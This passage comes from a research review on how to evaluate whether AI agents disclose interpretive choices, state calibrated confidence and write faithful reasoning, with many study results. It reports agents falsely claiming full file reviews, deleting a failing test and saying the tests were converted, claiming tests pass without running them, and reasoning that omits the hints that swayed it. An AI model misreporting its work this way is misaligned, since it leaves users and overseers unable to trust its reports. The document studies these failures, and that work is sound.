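The second row mainly tests the tool. If an agent's lookups return the same information whether there is one reservation or two, the agent has no basis for behaving differently, so an evaluator shouldn't count identical behavior as a failure to notice. The missing information can still lead to harm. In one simulated shop, the search tool returned the wrong one of two customers with the same name and zip code, and even the two newest models tested there changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

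When the tool reported two matches, the earlier agents often cancelled a reservation anyway. Most could report the number of matches correctly when the researchers asked separately, but most of those agents still went ahead in at least a quarter of runs. The newest models always opened the second record and then never cancelled either reservation.

Zhao and colleagues also had users make false statements. A user might ask the agent to delete a folder and add "It is empty" when the tool reported one item inside. The agents that had reliably deleted empty folders, or done the equivalent in similar tasks, went ahead in 28% of these cases, compared with 67% when the user said nothing about the contents. The false statement apparently gave them something to check. But when the user said there was only one reservation and the tool reported two, the rate rose from 65% to 78%. The researchers suggest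 that these agents check what a user says about the record they are about to change but accept statements about other records.

In the folder case, the agent should report a false assumption, while an agent that cancels one of two matching reservations without asking should mark that as an interpretive choice. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to undo the action, to test whether they would at least tell the user afterwards. Twelve went ahead in some runs despite a reported second match, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the second match in at most half of those runs.

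## Testing what the agent volunteers and what it says only when asked

An agent may notice that the instructions left something open and still not tell the user. To test for this, an evaluator can score the agent's final report as written, then question the agent about the same run. Suppose the report on the customer export omits the quarter the file covers. If the agent correctly answers "Which quarter did you use, and did I specify it?", it could have told the manager but didn't. If it answers incorrectly, asking it for fuller reports won't help her.

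No study seems to have tested how accurately agents label which of their actions were instructed and which they chose themselves. The closest design is in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a study protocol with no results yet. The researchers will use a script to find every outside library that coding agents add to a program, then calculate what share of these the agents name in their messages to the user. They will test agents with and without a standing rule to list new libraries, and predict agents will leave some out even with the rule.

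The study should measure recall well, because a library the user didn't ask for is often an interpretive choice, and a script can find it without anyone's judgment. It won't measure precision, because an agent isn't penalized for listing libraries the user requested. The researchers plan to adjust the rule's wording until agents in a pilot follow it consistently, so the results will show what a well-tuned rule can achieve, which may be more than a typical rule does.

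For now, the evidence comes from studies of reporting in general. They cover failed attempts, skipped files and untested claims along with interpretive choices.

### What a reader can learn from the reports

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called CTXGAP from coding-agent sessions on 37 software problems. In each session, they told the agent in four steps to investigate, write a fix, run the tests, and assess the remaining risks. After each step, a language model read the full record, picked out facts about the work so far, and wrote questions about them. This produced 4,799 usable questions.

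The agent answered the questions from an isolated copy of its session, without running any tools. A separate model tried to answer the same questions from different parts of the record. Partly correct answers earned half credit.

| Who answered | Average length of the material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | – | 93.6% |
| A reader with the full record | 167,389 characters | 92.7% |
| A reader with the terminal display | 25,477 characters | 73.6% |
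| A reader with all the agent's reports | 6,564 characters | 52.0% |
| A reader with only the latest report | 2,565 characters | 23.9% |

The gap between the full record and the reports is 40.7 points (95% interval 37.3 to 43.8). It was still 34.8 points at the end of the 30 sessions in which the agent had fixed the problem, so it doesn't come only from sessions that went badly.

In one session on Django, a web framework, the agent worked out that its change could cause a server error on some sites when someone changed their password and then returned on another device. The user had just asked it to assess the remaining risks, but its reports left this risk out.

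The 93.6% score measures how well the agent answers good questions. A model that had read the whole record wrote those questions. The manager couldn't have written them, because she doesn't know that the agent found two mailing lists. The score also isn't evidence of self-knowledge, since an outside reader with the full record did almost as well.

The gap was 39.8 points when DeepSeek's model did all the question-writing, answering and grading in place of HY4-preview, which had done most of it and might have favoured details that few people care about. The gap was 36.9 points on 74 questions that two models both classified as not depending on exact file names or commands, which a good report can leave out. The 37 problems were easier than average for the larger set Xu and colleagues had collected, and the gap on the other 39 problems was wider, at 46.2 points.

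### Rejected options go missing

Xu and colleagues sorted the questions by the kind of information requested. Each gap below is the agent's score minus the score of a reader who had all the agent's reports.

| Kind of information | Questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 437 | 82.3 points |
| Rejected options | 120 | 64.3 points |
| Assumptions | 102 | 38.4 points |
| Decisions | 298 | 32.9 points |
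| Risks | 415 | 28.5 points |
| All questions | 4,799 | 41.6 points |

Readers learned more about the agent's decisions than about most other things, but much less about the options it had rejected. This is a poor basis for marks, because a mark has to name the alternative. An agent that reports this way might tell the manager that the file covers July to September without mentioning that "last quarter" could have meant August to October.

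The categories don't match interpretive choices exactly, because a decision may follow directly from the instructions. The researchers didn't compare the agents' decisions with what the user had requested, so the figures don't measure how many interpretive choices the reports left out, or how often an agent presented its own choice as an instruction.

A general request for more information barely helped. When the researchers added a summary of current progress to the reports, the gap for decisions fell from 32.9 to 32.7 points and the gap for rejected options from 64.3 to 64.0, while the gap for assumptions grew slightly.

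### Mentioned but insufficient

In the human-checked sample, the most common kind of missing information was what Xu and colleagues call "mentioned but insufficient", meaning that the report refers to something in too little detail to answer the question about it.

In one case, the agent wrote two test scripts. One stood in for a database program and printed the settings it received, and the other started a database session with and without a password. The report mentioned a test with a fake database program, but not that there were two scripts or what each did. A reader with the full record answered the question about the scripts correctly in all three attempts, while a reader with the reports failed all three.

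Few users would need to know about those scripts, but the same vagueness does more damage when the agent has made an interpretive choice.

In 99 such cases, Xu and colleagues added a further mention of these things to the report, which changed the reader's score by −0.2 points. Adding evidence from the record produced a score 18.9 points higher than adding the mention. Some of that evidence nearly repeated the expected answer, but the gain was still 13.8 points after excluding the cases where the two were most similar. An evaluator who checks only whether a report mentions a subject will therefore overrate the report.

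### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset of developers using coding agents on their own projects. On average, the final report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

This figure depends heavily on the counting method, which matches each claim in a report to at most one action. "Updated the function everywhere it is used" therefore counts as mentioning one edit, even if the agent made twelve. A report with the median four claims, about a session with the median 59 actions, can't score above 7%, however informative it is.

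The method also used a language model to match claims to actions when simple rules couldn't. This model, whose leniency towards agents was described earlier, failed the researchers' validation. On 99 claims that the researchers also judged by hand, the model marked 67% as supported by the log, while the researchers marked 36%. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support.

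They kept the 9.4% figure, arguing that a lenient model can only overstate how many actions the reports mention. That is true of the model's errors, but counting one action per claim lowers the figure. The 9.4% is best read as a measure of how short the reports are compared with the work.

### When leaving something out is a fault

A summary has to leave some actions out, since a report that covered every action would duplicate the log. The share of actions that a report mentions is also a weak guide to whether the work went well. The share left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

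A better standard is whether the missing fact would change what the reader does next. Xu and colleagues asked two models which questions in a sample from the study would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 questions that both models considered relevant, the gap between the full record and the reports was 36.1 points, so the reports omitted more than trivia.

They also had a model play the supervisor and write the next instruction. Giving it a fact missing from the reports changed the instruction in 71.8% of cases. But giving it a fact it already had changed the instruction in 52.5%, so a large part of the effect comes from adding anything. The researchers checked seven of the instructions written after the model was given a missing fact, and only one explicitly addressed that fact.

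Lack of space explains only part of the problem. In one experiment, a model with the full record rewrote the reports at about their original length, and readers' scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5%.

Failing to report an interpretive choice is easier to condemn than most omissions, because often nothing else will reveal the choice. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) put one point open to two readings in each of 40 programming tasks and had three models write tests from the same requirements. Of the 600 sets of tests, 42.7% contained no test that could distinguish the two readings. If such tests passed and the agent's report didn't mention the choice, the user would have no sign that there had been two readings.

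### Reports that resemble the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of six action types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands. Then they measured whether the report's sequence fitted better inside the plan's or the log's.

In the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, the reports generally didn't match the plan more closely than they matched the log. But the further the agent departed from its plan, the closer its report tended to be to the plan relative to the log (a correlation of 0.55). In the sessions with the largest departures, the typical report resembled the plan more than the log.

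The measure itself produces part of this pattern. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. Anything in the report that fits the plan then also fits the log, so the report can't be closer to the plan than to the log. The further the agent departs from its plan, the closer the report can be to the plan relative to the log, which creates some correlation by itself. But a departure doesn't force the report to be closer to the plan, so the result for the largest departures is still suggestive.

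For interpretive choices, the worrying case would be an agent that plans to use the fiscal quarter, can't find the company's fiscal calendar, exports July to September instead, and then reports that it used the fiscal quarter. Sorting actions into six types would miss this, because the planned query and the actual one are the same type.

### Assumptions the models did not volunteer

Zhang and Coston measured what models volunteer when they do the analysis correctly. One version of their prompt told the models to train a risk predictor only on people who had not received the intervention, such as children whose cases the agency did not open. This works only under certain assumptions, including that nothing outside the records influenced both the agency's decision and the child's later risk. If hotline workers open more cases when a caller sounds frightened but don't record it, the children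 in the unopened cases may be safer than they appear in the data.

The prompt didn't ask for assumptions, and few responses named one. Among responses that used a suitable procedure, 13 of 534 (2.4%) from the six older models named an assumption, compared with 95 of 450 (21.1%) from the five newer ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named one in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses, compared with 25 of 120 for the other four newer models combined. In healthcare, the five newer models together named one in only 17 of 150 responses, so Claude Opus 5.5 can't have been as consistent there.

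These figures don't directly measure interpretive choices that the models didn't flag, because the prompt dictated the procedure. The models instead left out a condition that the result depends on, which a user also needs to know.

The study separately counted responses that claimed to predict the intended outcome when their code did something else, or that described their code wrongly. With no methodological guidance, the newer models made such misleading statements in only 5 of 450 responses. The mismatch described earlier, in which the explanation recognised the main problem but the code ignored it, was far more common. Among the responses with this mismatch, an automated judge found an explicit warning that the code did not predict the intended outcome in 63 of the 86 child-welfare responses and all 21 employment responses, but only 25 of the 60 healthcare responses.

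### Thinking more and telling no more

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, tested whether giving customer-service agents more room to think improves their reports. They made the agents write private notes before each step. The notes didn't reliably lead to longer messages to the customer, and the agents completed fewer tasks in 10 of 15 combinations of model and setting.

In one example, a customer wanted to remove a garden hose from a pending order, but the shop's system could only cancel whole orders. The agent without private notes explained this, and the customer decided not to cancel. The agent with private notes asked her only to confirm the cancellation and its reason, so she agreed without knowing about this limit.

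The second agent's note lists what to confirm with the customer but doesn't mention the rule, so it gives no sign that the agent knew the rule and withheld it. A larger experiment also suggests that the private notes often lacked the missing information. The researchers took failed conversations and edited the agent's message just before its first change to the shop's records. Adding facts from a matching successful conversation corrected that change in 11.7% of cases where it had been wrong. Adding content from the agent's own notes corrected it in 6.5%, hardly more than the 6.1% from just making the message longer.

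A prompt telling agents to disclose relevant facts before asking for a decision raised GPT-4o's success rate from 52.3% to 57.6% when it had to write notes. However, the success rate measures completed tasks rather than how much the agent disclosed. Both models in the editing experiment, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, are old, so newer agents may do better.

If the agent marks its choice of quarter only in the final report, the manager can correct the quarter and run the export again, but can't take back a file that has already reached the contractors. An agent therefore needs to raise such a choice before sending anything.

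### Silence and false claims

An evaluator should count an agent that never mentions the quarter separately from one that names the wrong quarter, even though both leave the manager misinformed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counted these two kinds of failure separately for file reviews. In the five tasks of its benchmark, OverclaimBench, agents had to review a set of files, for example in a security audit, and report the scope of their review. The researchers checked the record of each run to see whether at least one distinctive line from every file had reached the agent.

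In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. A language model then compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of missed files. The table shows the results for these incomplete runs.

| Model | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
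| Grok-4.6 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| All 12 models | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Claude Opus 5 would rank first if an evaluator counted only omissions, but Grok-4.6 would rank far ahead of it on false claims alone. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more of the defects the researchers had planted (76.8%) than agents that falsely claimed a full one (58.2%), but users of the agents that admitted it at least knew that the review was incomplete.

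These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from the research organisation Transluce's own work. An automated judge checked them for "overselling", which includes declaring unfinished work done and overstating certainty. It found severe cases in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's.

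In one of these sessions, an agent asked to convert a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. The 1.8% excludes milder cases, because a session counted as severe only if the misreporting was flagrant or had serious consequences. That figure is therefore compatible with the short reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in the same collection. Those reports can omit most of what the agent did without being seriously false.

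Some claims are hard to place in either group. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched the test files but never ran them. The tests might well have passed if run, but the agent had no evidence that they would.

OverclaimBench and the Transluce study both concern reporting in general. An agent that skips files it was told to review, or deletes a test it was told to convert, has broken an instruction rather than interpreted one. An agent might be more willing to disclose an interpretive choice, since the user has less reason to object to it, but it might also be less likely to think of the choice as something to disclose. Neither study can show whether agents disclose interpretive choices more or less often than broken instructions.

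### How to ask

OverclaimBench shows that a general request can fail. Its agents were supposed to report their scope, but most of those with gaps didn't do so honestly. Asking an agent about its habits is even less informative. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to choose from a list how they typically deal with their own mistakes, rather than how they ideally would. They picked explicit admission in 96.4% of answers, but explicitly admitted the mistake in only 22.9% of the cases where they corrected themselves during tasks.

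What the agent is asked about also matters. Mitsui gave a model the requirements, tests and finished program for ten tasks and asked where the program might differ from what the user intended. Only 4 of 30 reviews named the ambiguity Mitsui had planted. When Mitsui asked about the requirements instead, all 30 did. But these reviews listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the planted ambiguity. Some of the others may have been real ambiguities that Mitsui hadn't planted, but the user would still have to sort through them.

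Mitsui's result seems to conflict with Wu's finding that models do better when asked about choices in the finished code than when asked what they would have clarified. But Mitsui checked only whether a review found one known point, while Wu's score also penalised false entries. Mitsui's question about the finished program also asked for possible mistakes, and a model may not count a permitted reading of the instructions as a mistake. In both studies, the model reviewed finished work it was given, so an agent asked about its own run could respond differently.

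For the customer export, the evaluator could save the final report, make several copies of the finished session and ask each copy one question, so that one question can't reveal the answer to another. The manager could realistically ask a broad question such as "Which of my instructions did you have to interpret?" A narrow question, such as "Which quarter did you use, and what else could I have meant?", tests whether the agent can explain a particular choice once someone points to it. As a control, the evaluator should also ask about points that the request settled, such as whether the manager asked for a spreadsheet or the agent chose one.

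## Asking how confident the agent is in each reading

An agent can tell the manager that "last quarter" has two readings without saying how likely it is to have picked the one she meant. A mark can include its estimate, for example "used the calendar quarter, 60% sure this is what you wanted". She could then check the most doubtful choices first.

An evaluator can score the agent's stated confidence only if it refers to a definite event. For an interpretive choice, the natural event is that the user endorses the reading when she sees the alternatives. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) uses simulated users for this. Each has fixed preferences that settle every open point in a request, so the evaluator knows which choices each user would endorse. One simulated manager might want fiscal quarters and the in-house mailing list, while another wants calendar quarters and the wider list. But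 the evaluator also decides how many users prefer fiscal quarters, and an agent's 60% confidence in that reading can only be accurate for that mix of users.

### Words, numbers and repeated runs

An agent can express its confidence in words, such as "probably", or as a number. An evaluator can also run it many times and measure how often it makes the same choice.

Confidence is hardest to interpret when the agent expresses it in words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use hedges consistently by their own standards. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by generating more responses and measuring the share that didn't contradict it, then averaged these estimates for each hedge. The averages predicted confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 within one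 set of questions, but 0.12 to 0.29 on other sets. For most models, the order of the hedges' averages was similar across sets, but largely because hedged sentences differed from unhedged ones. When the researchers excluded unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So the manager can learn something from whether the agent hedged, but probably not from whether it wrote "likely" or "probably".

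Confidence is easier to score when the agent gives it as a number. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model for the probability that each line of a program is correct and will stay unedited. An evaluator could similarly list the agent's choices and ask the agent how likely the user is to leave each one unchanged.

Repeated runs measure how often the agent chooses each reading. If it uses the calendar quarter in 95 runs out of 100, that doesn't mean there is a 95% chance the manager wants the calendar quarter. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) removed a key detail from each of 539 clear questions. The five models they tested almost never asked for clarification and usually settled on one reading and answered consistently. As a result, standard measures of uncertainty were lower for the altered questions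 than for clear questions the models got wrong.

An earlier result seems to conflict with this. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* that, on ambiguous questions, agreement between repeated answers was better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer. But they counted an answer as correct if it fitted any reading of the question, while Goloburda and colleagues counted every answer to an ambiguous question as wrong. So agreement can suggest that an answer fits some reading without showing that the user meant that reading.

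### Doubt about the request and doubt about the facts

An agent may be unsure what the manager meant, or sure what she meant but unsure of a fact it needs. A single confidence score combines both kinds of uncertainty. One way to separate them uses entropy, a measure from information theory of how spread out the probability is across a set of possibilities. If the possibilities have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, the entropy in bits is −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …). It is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 when there are only two possible outcomes and they are equally likely.

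For an instruction *x*, a reading *R* and an action *A*:

H(A|x) = I(A;R|x) + H(A|x,R)

- **H(A|x)** is the total uncertainty about what the agent will do, given the instruction.
- **I(A;R|x)** is the part that would disappear, on average, if the agent learned which reading the user meant.
- **H(A|x,R)** is the average uncertainty that would remain.

Suppose the agent knows the dates of the last calendar and fiscal quarters but thinks the manager is equally likely to mean either one. Now suppose the manager explicitly asks for the last fiscal quarter, but the agent thinks the fiscal year is equally likely to start in January or February. In both cases, the agent considers July to September and August to October equally likely.

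| Case | Total uncertainty | Removed by settling the reading | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings, dates known | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One reading, fiscal year unknown | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The agent would be "50% sure" in both cases, but only in the first is it choosing how to interpret the instructions. In that case it should ask the manager or mark its choice, while in the second it should look up the fiscal calendar. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction between asking for clarification and retrieving facts.

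The decomposition comes from *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). One model writes several clarified versions of an input, and a second model answers each version repeatedly. Disagreement between the answers to different versions estimates the ambiguity, and variation among the answers to the same version estimates the rest of the uncertainty. The method adapts deep ensembles, which give the same input to several models, by keeping the model fixed and varying the input.

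They tested the method with GPT-3.5 on AmbigQA, the set of general-knowledge questions described earlier. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random ambiguous question scores higher than a random clear one. The method scored 0.72, compared with 0.55 for asking the model how confident it was that a question was ambiguous. Using the dataset's own clarifications raised the score to 0.90, so a large part of the difficulty is thinking of the right readings.

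Hou and colleagues call doubt about the request "aleatoric", meaning that no amount of learning by the model would remove it, and doubt about facts "epistemic". *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) objects to calling ambiguity irreducible when the proposed remedy is to reduce it by asking the user. The objection seems right for an agent that can ask questions. The epistemic term also includes variation unrelated to facts, such as the agent picking a different file name in every run, so an evaluator should group actions by the differences that matter to the user.

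The ambiguity term can also be wrong when the agent is mistaken about a fact. Suppose the agent is certain, incorrectly, that the fiscal year starts in January. Both readings then give it July to September, so settling the reading wouldn't change its action and I(A;R|x) is zero, but the manager may have meant August to October. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It also shows the reverse, where clarifications with the same meaning lead to different answers and make an instruction look ambiguous when it isn't.

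Nahum and colleagues propose measuring the entropy of the readings without generating any answers. A model lists clarifications, merges those that mean the same thing and, in one version, estimates how likely each reading is. Across three datasets, this version averaged an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best answer-based method, and needed far less computation. Neither score is high. If an agent used the method to mark actions that rested on its own interpretation, it would also count readings that make no practical difference. The study tested whether the estimates helped detect ambiguity. It did not test whether readings rated 60% likely were the intended ones 60% of the time, which the manager needs to know.

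One can also ask the agent for two separate ratings. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents rate at each step how underspecified the request was and how confident they were in their next action. Half the tasks lacked a detail, and the agents had to ask for clarification when the underspecification rating reached 0.5. Averaged over five models, the F1 score for asking on the right tasks was about 0.28 higher than with a single confidence score. But results varied widely, with GPT-5.1 scoring 0.64 in a simulated household and only 0.15 in a simulated shop. The extra ratings may also have distracted the agents slightly, since their average success rate across all the benchmarks was 27.0%, versus 28.6% with the single score.

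### What "80% sure" should mean

Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. For example, if an agent marks each of ten choices "80% sure" and the manager endorses eight, the marks are calibrated.

The Brier score measures the error of each mark separately. If *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 when the user endorses the choice and 0 when she doesn't, the score is the average of (*c* − *y*)², so a lower score is better. The eight endorsed choices each contribute 0.04 and the two rejected ones each contribute 0.64, so the score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. If the manager had endorsed only five, the score would have been 0.34.

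The perfectly calibrated marks still don't help the manager decide what to check. Suppose the eight endorsed choices concern formatting, and the two rejected ones concern the quarter and the mailing list. The agent was too cautious about the formatting and far too confident about the other two, but the errors cancel out in the average. All ten marks are the same, so she has no reason to check the mailing list before the font. An agent that gave the eight good choices 95% and the two bad ones 20% would have a Brier score of 0.01 and would show her which two to check.

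The Brier score also gives an agent no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance of endorsement is *p* and the agent states a confidence of *c*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. If the true chance is 80%, the expected score is 0.16 for an agent that states 80% and 0.20 for one that states 100%.

An evaluator should therefore report both the Brier score and AUROC, which here is the probability that a random endorsed choice has a higher stated confidence than a random rejected one. The agent that writes 80% everywhere would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

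### From factual answers to readings

Research on stated confidence began with factual questions. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) studied whether GPT-3 could state calibrated probabilities for its answers to arithmetic problems. Tian and colleagues (2023) asked models for an answer and then for their confidence in it, and Xiong and colleagues, in work that first appeared the same year, compared ways of prompting for that confidence. Yona and colleagues (2024) instead examined whether the decisiveness of a model's wording matches its internal confidence, regardless of whether the answer is correct. *MetaFaith* (2025) extended this comparison beyond the two sets of short questions that Yona and colleagues had used.

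Such comparisons depend on how researchers estimate internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three estimates to the same written reasoning. On a set of very hard expert questions, the model QwQ-32B's confidence was 0.82 when estimated from its internal states, 0.61 from the probabilities of its words, and 0.70 from agreement between resampled steps. A judge rated the decisiveness of its wording at 0.55. Only 11% of its answers were correct, so all four figures were far too high. That matters more to a user here than whether the wording overstated or understated the model's confidence.

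*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found similar overconfidence in a small forecasting model. Its predictions came true 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% of the time when it was 75%. A probe of the model's internal states ranked the predictions about as well as the stated confidence did, but had half the calibration error. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used such an internal signal to adjust models' stated confidence, which improved their calibration four- to sevenfold.

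These studies concern questions with a correct answer. Their warnings about hedges and overconfidence probably carry over to readings, but the idea that stated confidence should match a model's own consistency does not. An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance the manager meant the calendar quarter may sensibly use that reading in every run. If it then said it was "60% sure", it would score poorly on a test of the kind Yona and colleagues proposed, because its behaviour is perfectly consistent, even though the manager needs to know that it is only 60% sure.

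### Confidence over long tasks

Studies of agents mostly test how well they predict whether the whole task will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a fresh copy of each model review the code changes from 100 difficult software tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate when the true rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when it was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad changes about equally, so it didn't help tell them apart.

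Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Last Step Matters* that, on long web-research tasks, the confidence agents stated at the end separated successful runs from failed ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Stated confidence still differed from actual success by an average of 34 percentage points, though a developer can correct the numbers afterwards without changing their order. Halfway through, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60, apparently because agents often abandoned one line of search for another. It was 0.66 to 0.78 at the same stage of command-line tasks, where agents changed direction less often.

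Such weak early confidence would be a serious problem for choices the manager can't undo, such as the mailing list. But confidence in a reading may hold up better during a run than confidence in success, because whether the manager meant the fiscal quarter doesn't depend on how the rest of the export goes. The agent may still find old exports that change its estimate.

Training can improve an agent's estimates of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small agent state its confidence at each step and rewarded it according to the Brier score of that confidence, measured against whether the whole task succeeded. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of this gain reflects how far along the agent was, because a predictor given only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained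 agent in two of the three environments.

To train confidence in readings the same way, a developer would need data from real corrections or simulated users on which choices users endorse. In Hathidara's other results, the trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An agent trained on endorsements might learn which requests tend to draw corrections without learning which of its choices will need one. It would then put much the same percentage on every mark in a report, and the manager still wouldn't know which to check first.

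## Checking the report against the agent's written reasoning

When a final report doesn't mention a choice, a reviewer can look for it in the agent's written reasoning. Suppose the reasoning for the customer export includes the line "Last quarter could be July to September or August to October. I'll use the calendar quarter." The agent evidently considered the fiscal quarter and rejected it, so if it doesn't tell the manager, it has failed to report a choice it had noticed. Stoisser and colleagues used this kind of evidence to separate what agents noticed from what they told the user.

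Reasoning that doesn't mention a choice between readings is much harder to interpret. If it contains only "Query orders from 1 July", the agent may never have considered the fiscal quarter, or it may have settled on a reading before it wrote anything, since models do a lot of computation that they don't put into words. Newer designs could make such unwritten choices more common. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth" to work outside the usual sequence of thoughts.

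### The hint test

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. To test this, researchers need to know part of the cause, and the simplest way is to supply it themselves. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models shifted towards the suggested answers without mentioning the suggestion in their explanations. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint.

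Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a version of this test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer. A model that ignored the hint has no influence to admit.
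4. Count how often the reasoning in these cases acknowledges the hint.

This produced 10,276 switched answers across 498 questions and five kinds of written hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
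|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that involved cheating more often than ordinary social hints. This is discouraging for interpretive choices, because the cues that affect how an agent reads its instructions are usually innocent, such as a memory note about what it did last time. Cornish and Rogers (2025), whose work Young reviews, found an even larger difference in DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

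Yanda Chen and colleagues reported faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, Young's higher figures don't show that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the judge graded more leniently, and the model may have been updated in the meantime.

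The choice of judge also affects the results within Young's own data. A second method, which accepted certain key phrases and sent the remaining cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the expert hints, it gave 97.3%, compared with Sonnet's 53.9%. Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so it could reject reasoning that mentioned the professor but claimed to reach the answer independently, while the second method could accept it.

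The third step is also somewhat noisy, because Young recorded only one answer per question without a hint. A model that is almost equally likely to give either of two answers may switch after any change to the prompt. If the hint's content played no part in the switch, leaving it out of the reasoning was correct.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong because the prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a short reply will naturally leave out the reasons. Still, a reviewer who reads only the answer would miss most of the available acknowledgements.

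### Tipping an ambiguous instruction

An evaluator can adapt the test by planting a cue that nudges the agent towards one permitted reading of an ambiguous instruction. The cue must not be good evidence of what the manager wants, or the agent's choice becomes an inference. Six old exports that use fiscal quarters would be too strong as evidence. An invitation in the shared folder to a party "for the end of the fiscal quarter" would show the agent the phrase without bearing on the request.

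She could run the export 100 times with this invitation and 100 times with one that just mentions an office party. Suppose the agent uses the fiscal quarter in 70 runs with the cue and 20 without it. As with clause removal, the comparison suggests that the cue changed the agent's choice in about 50 of the 70 runs, but she can't tell which ones.

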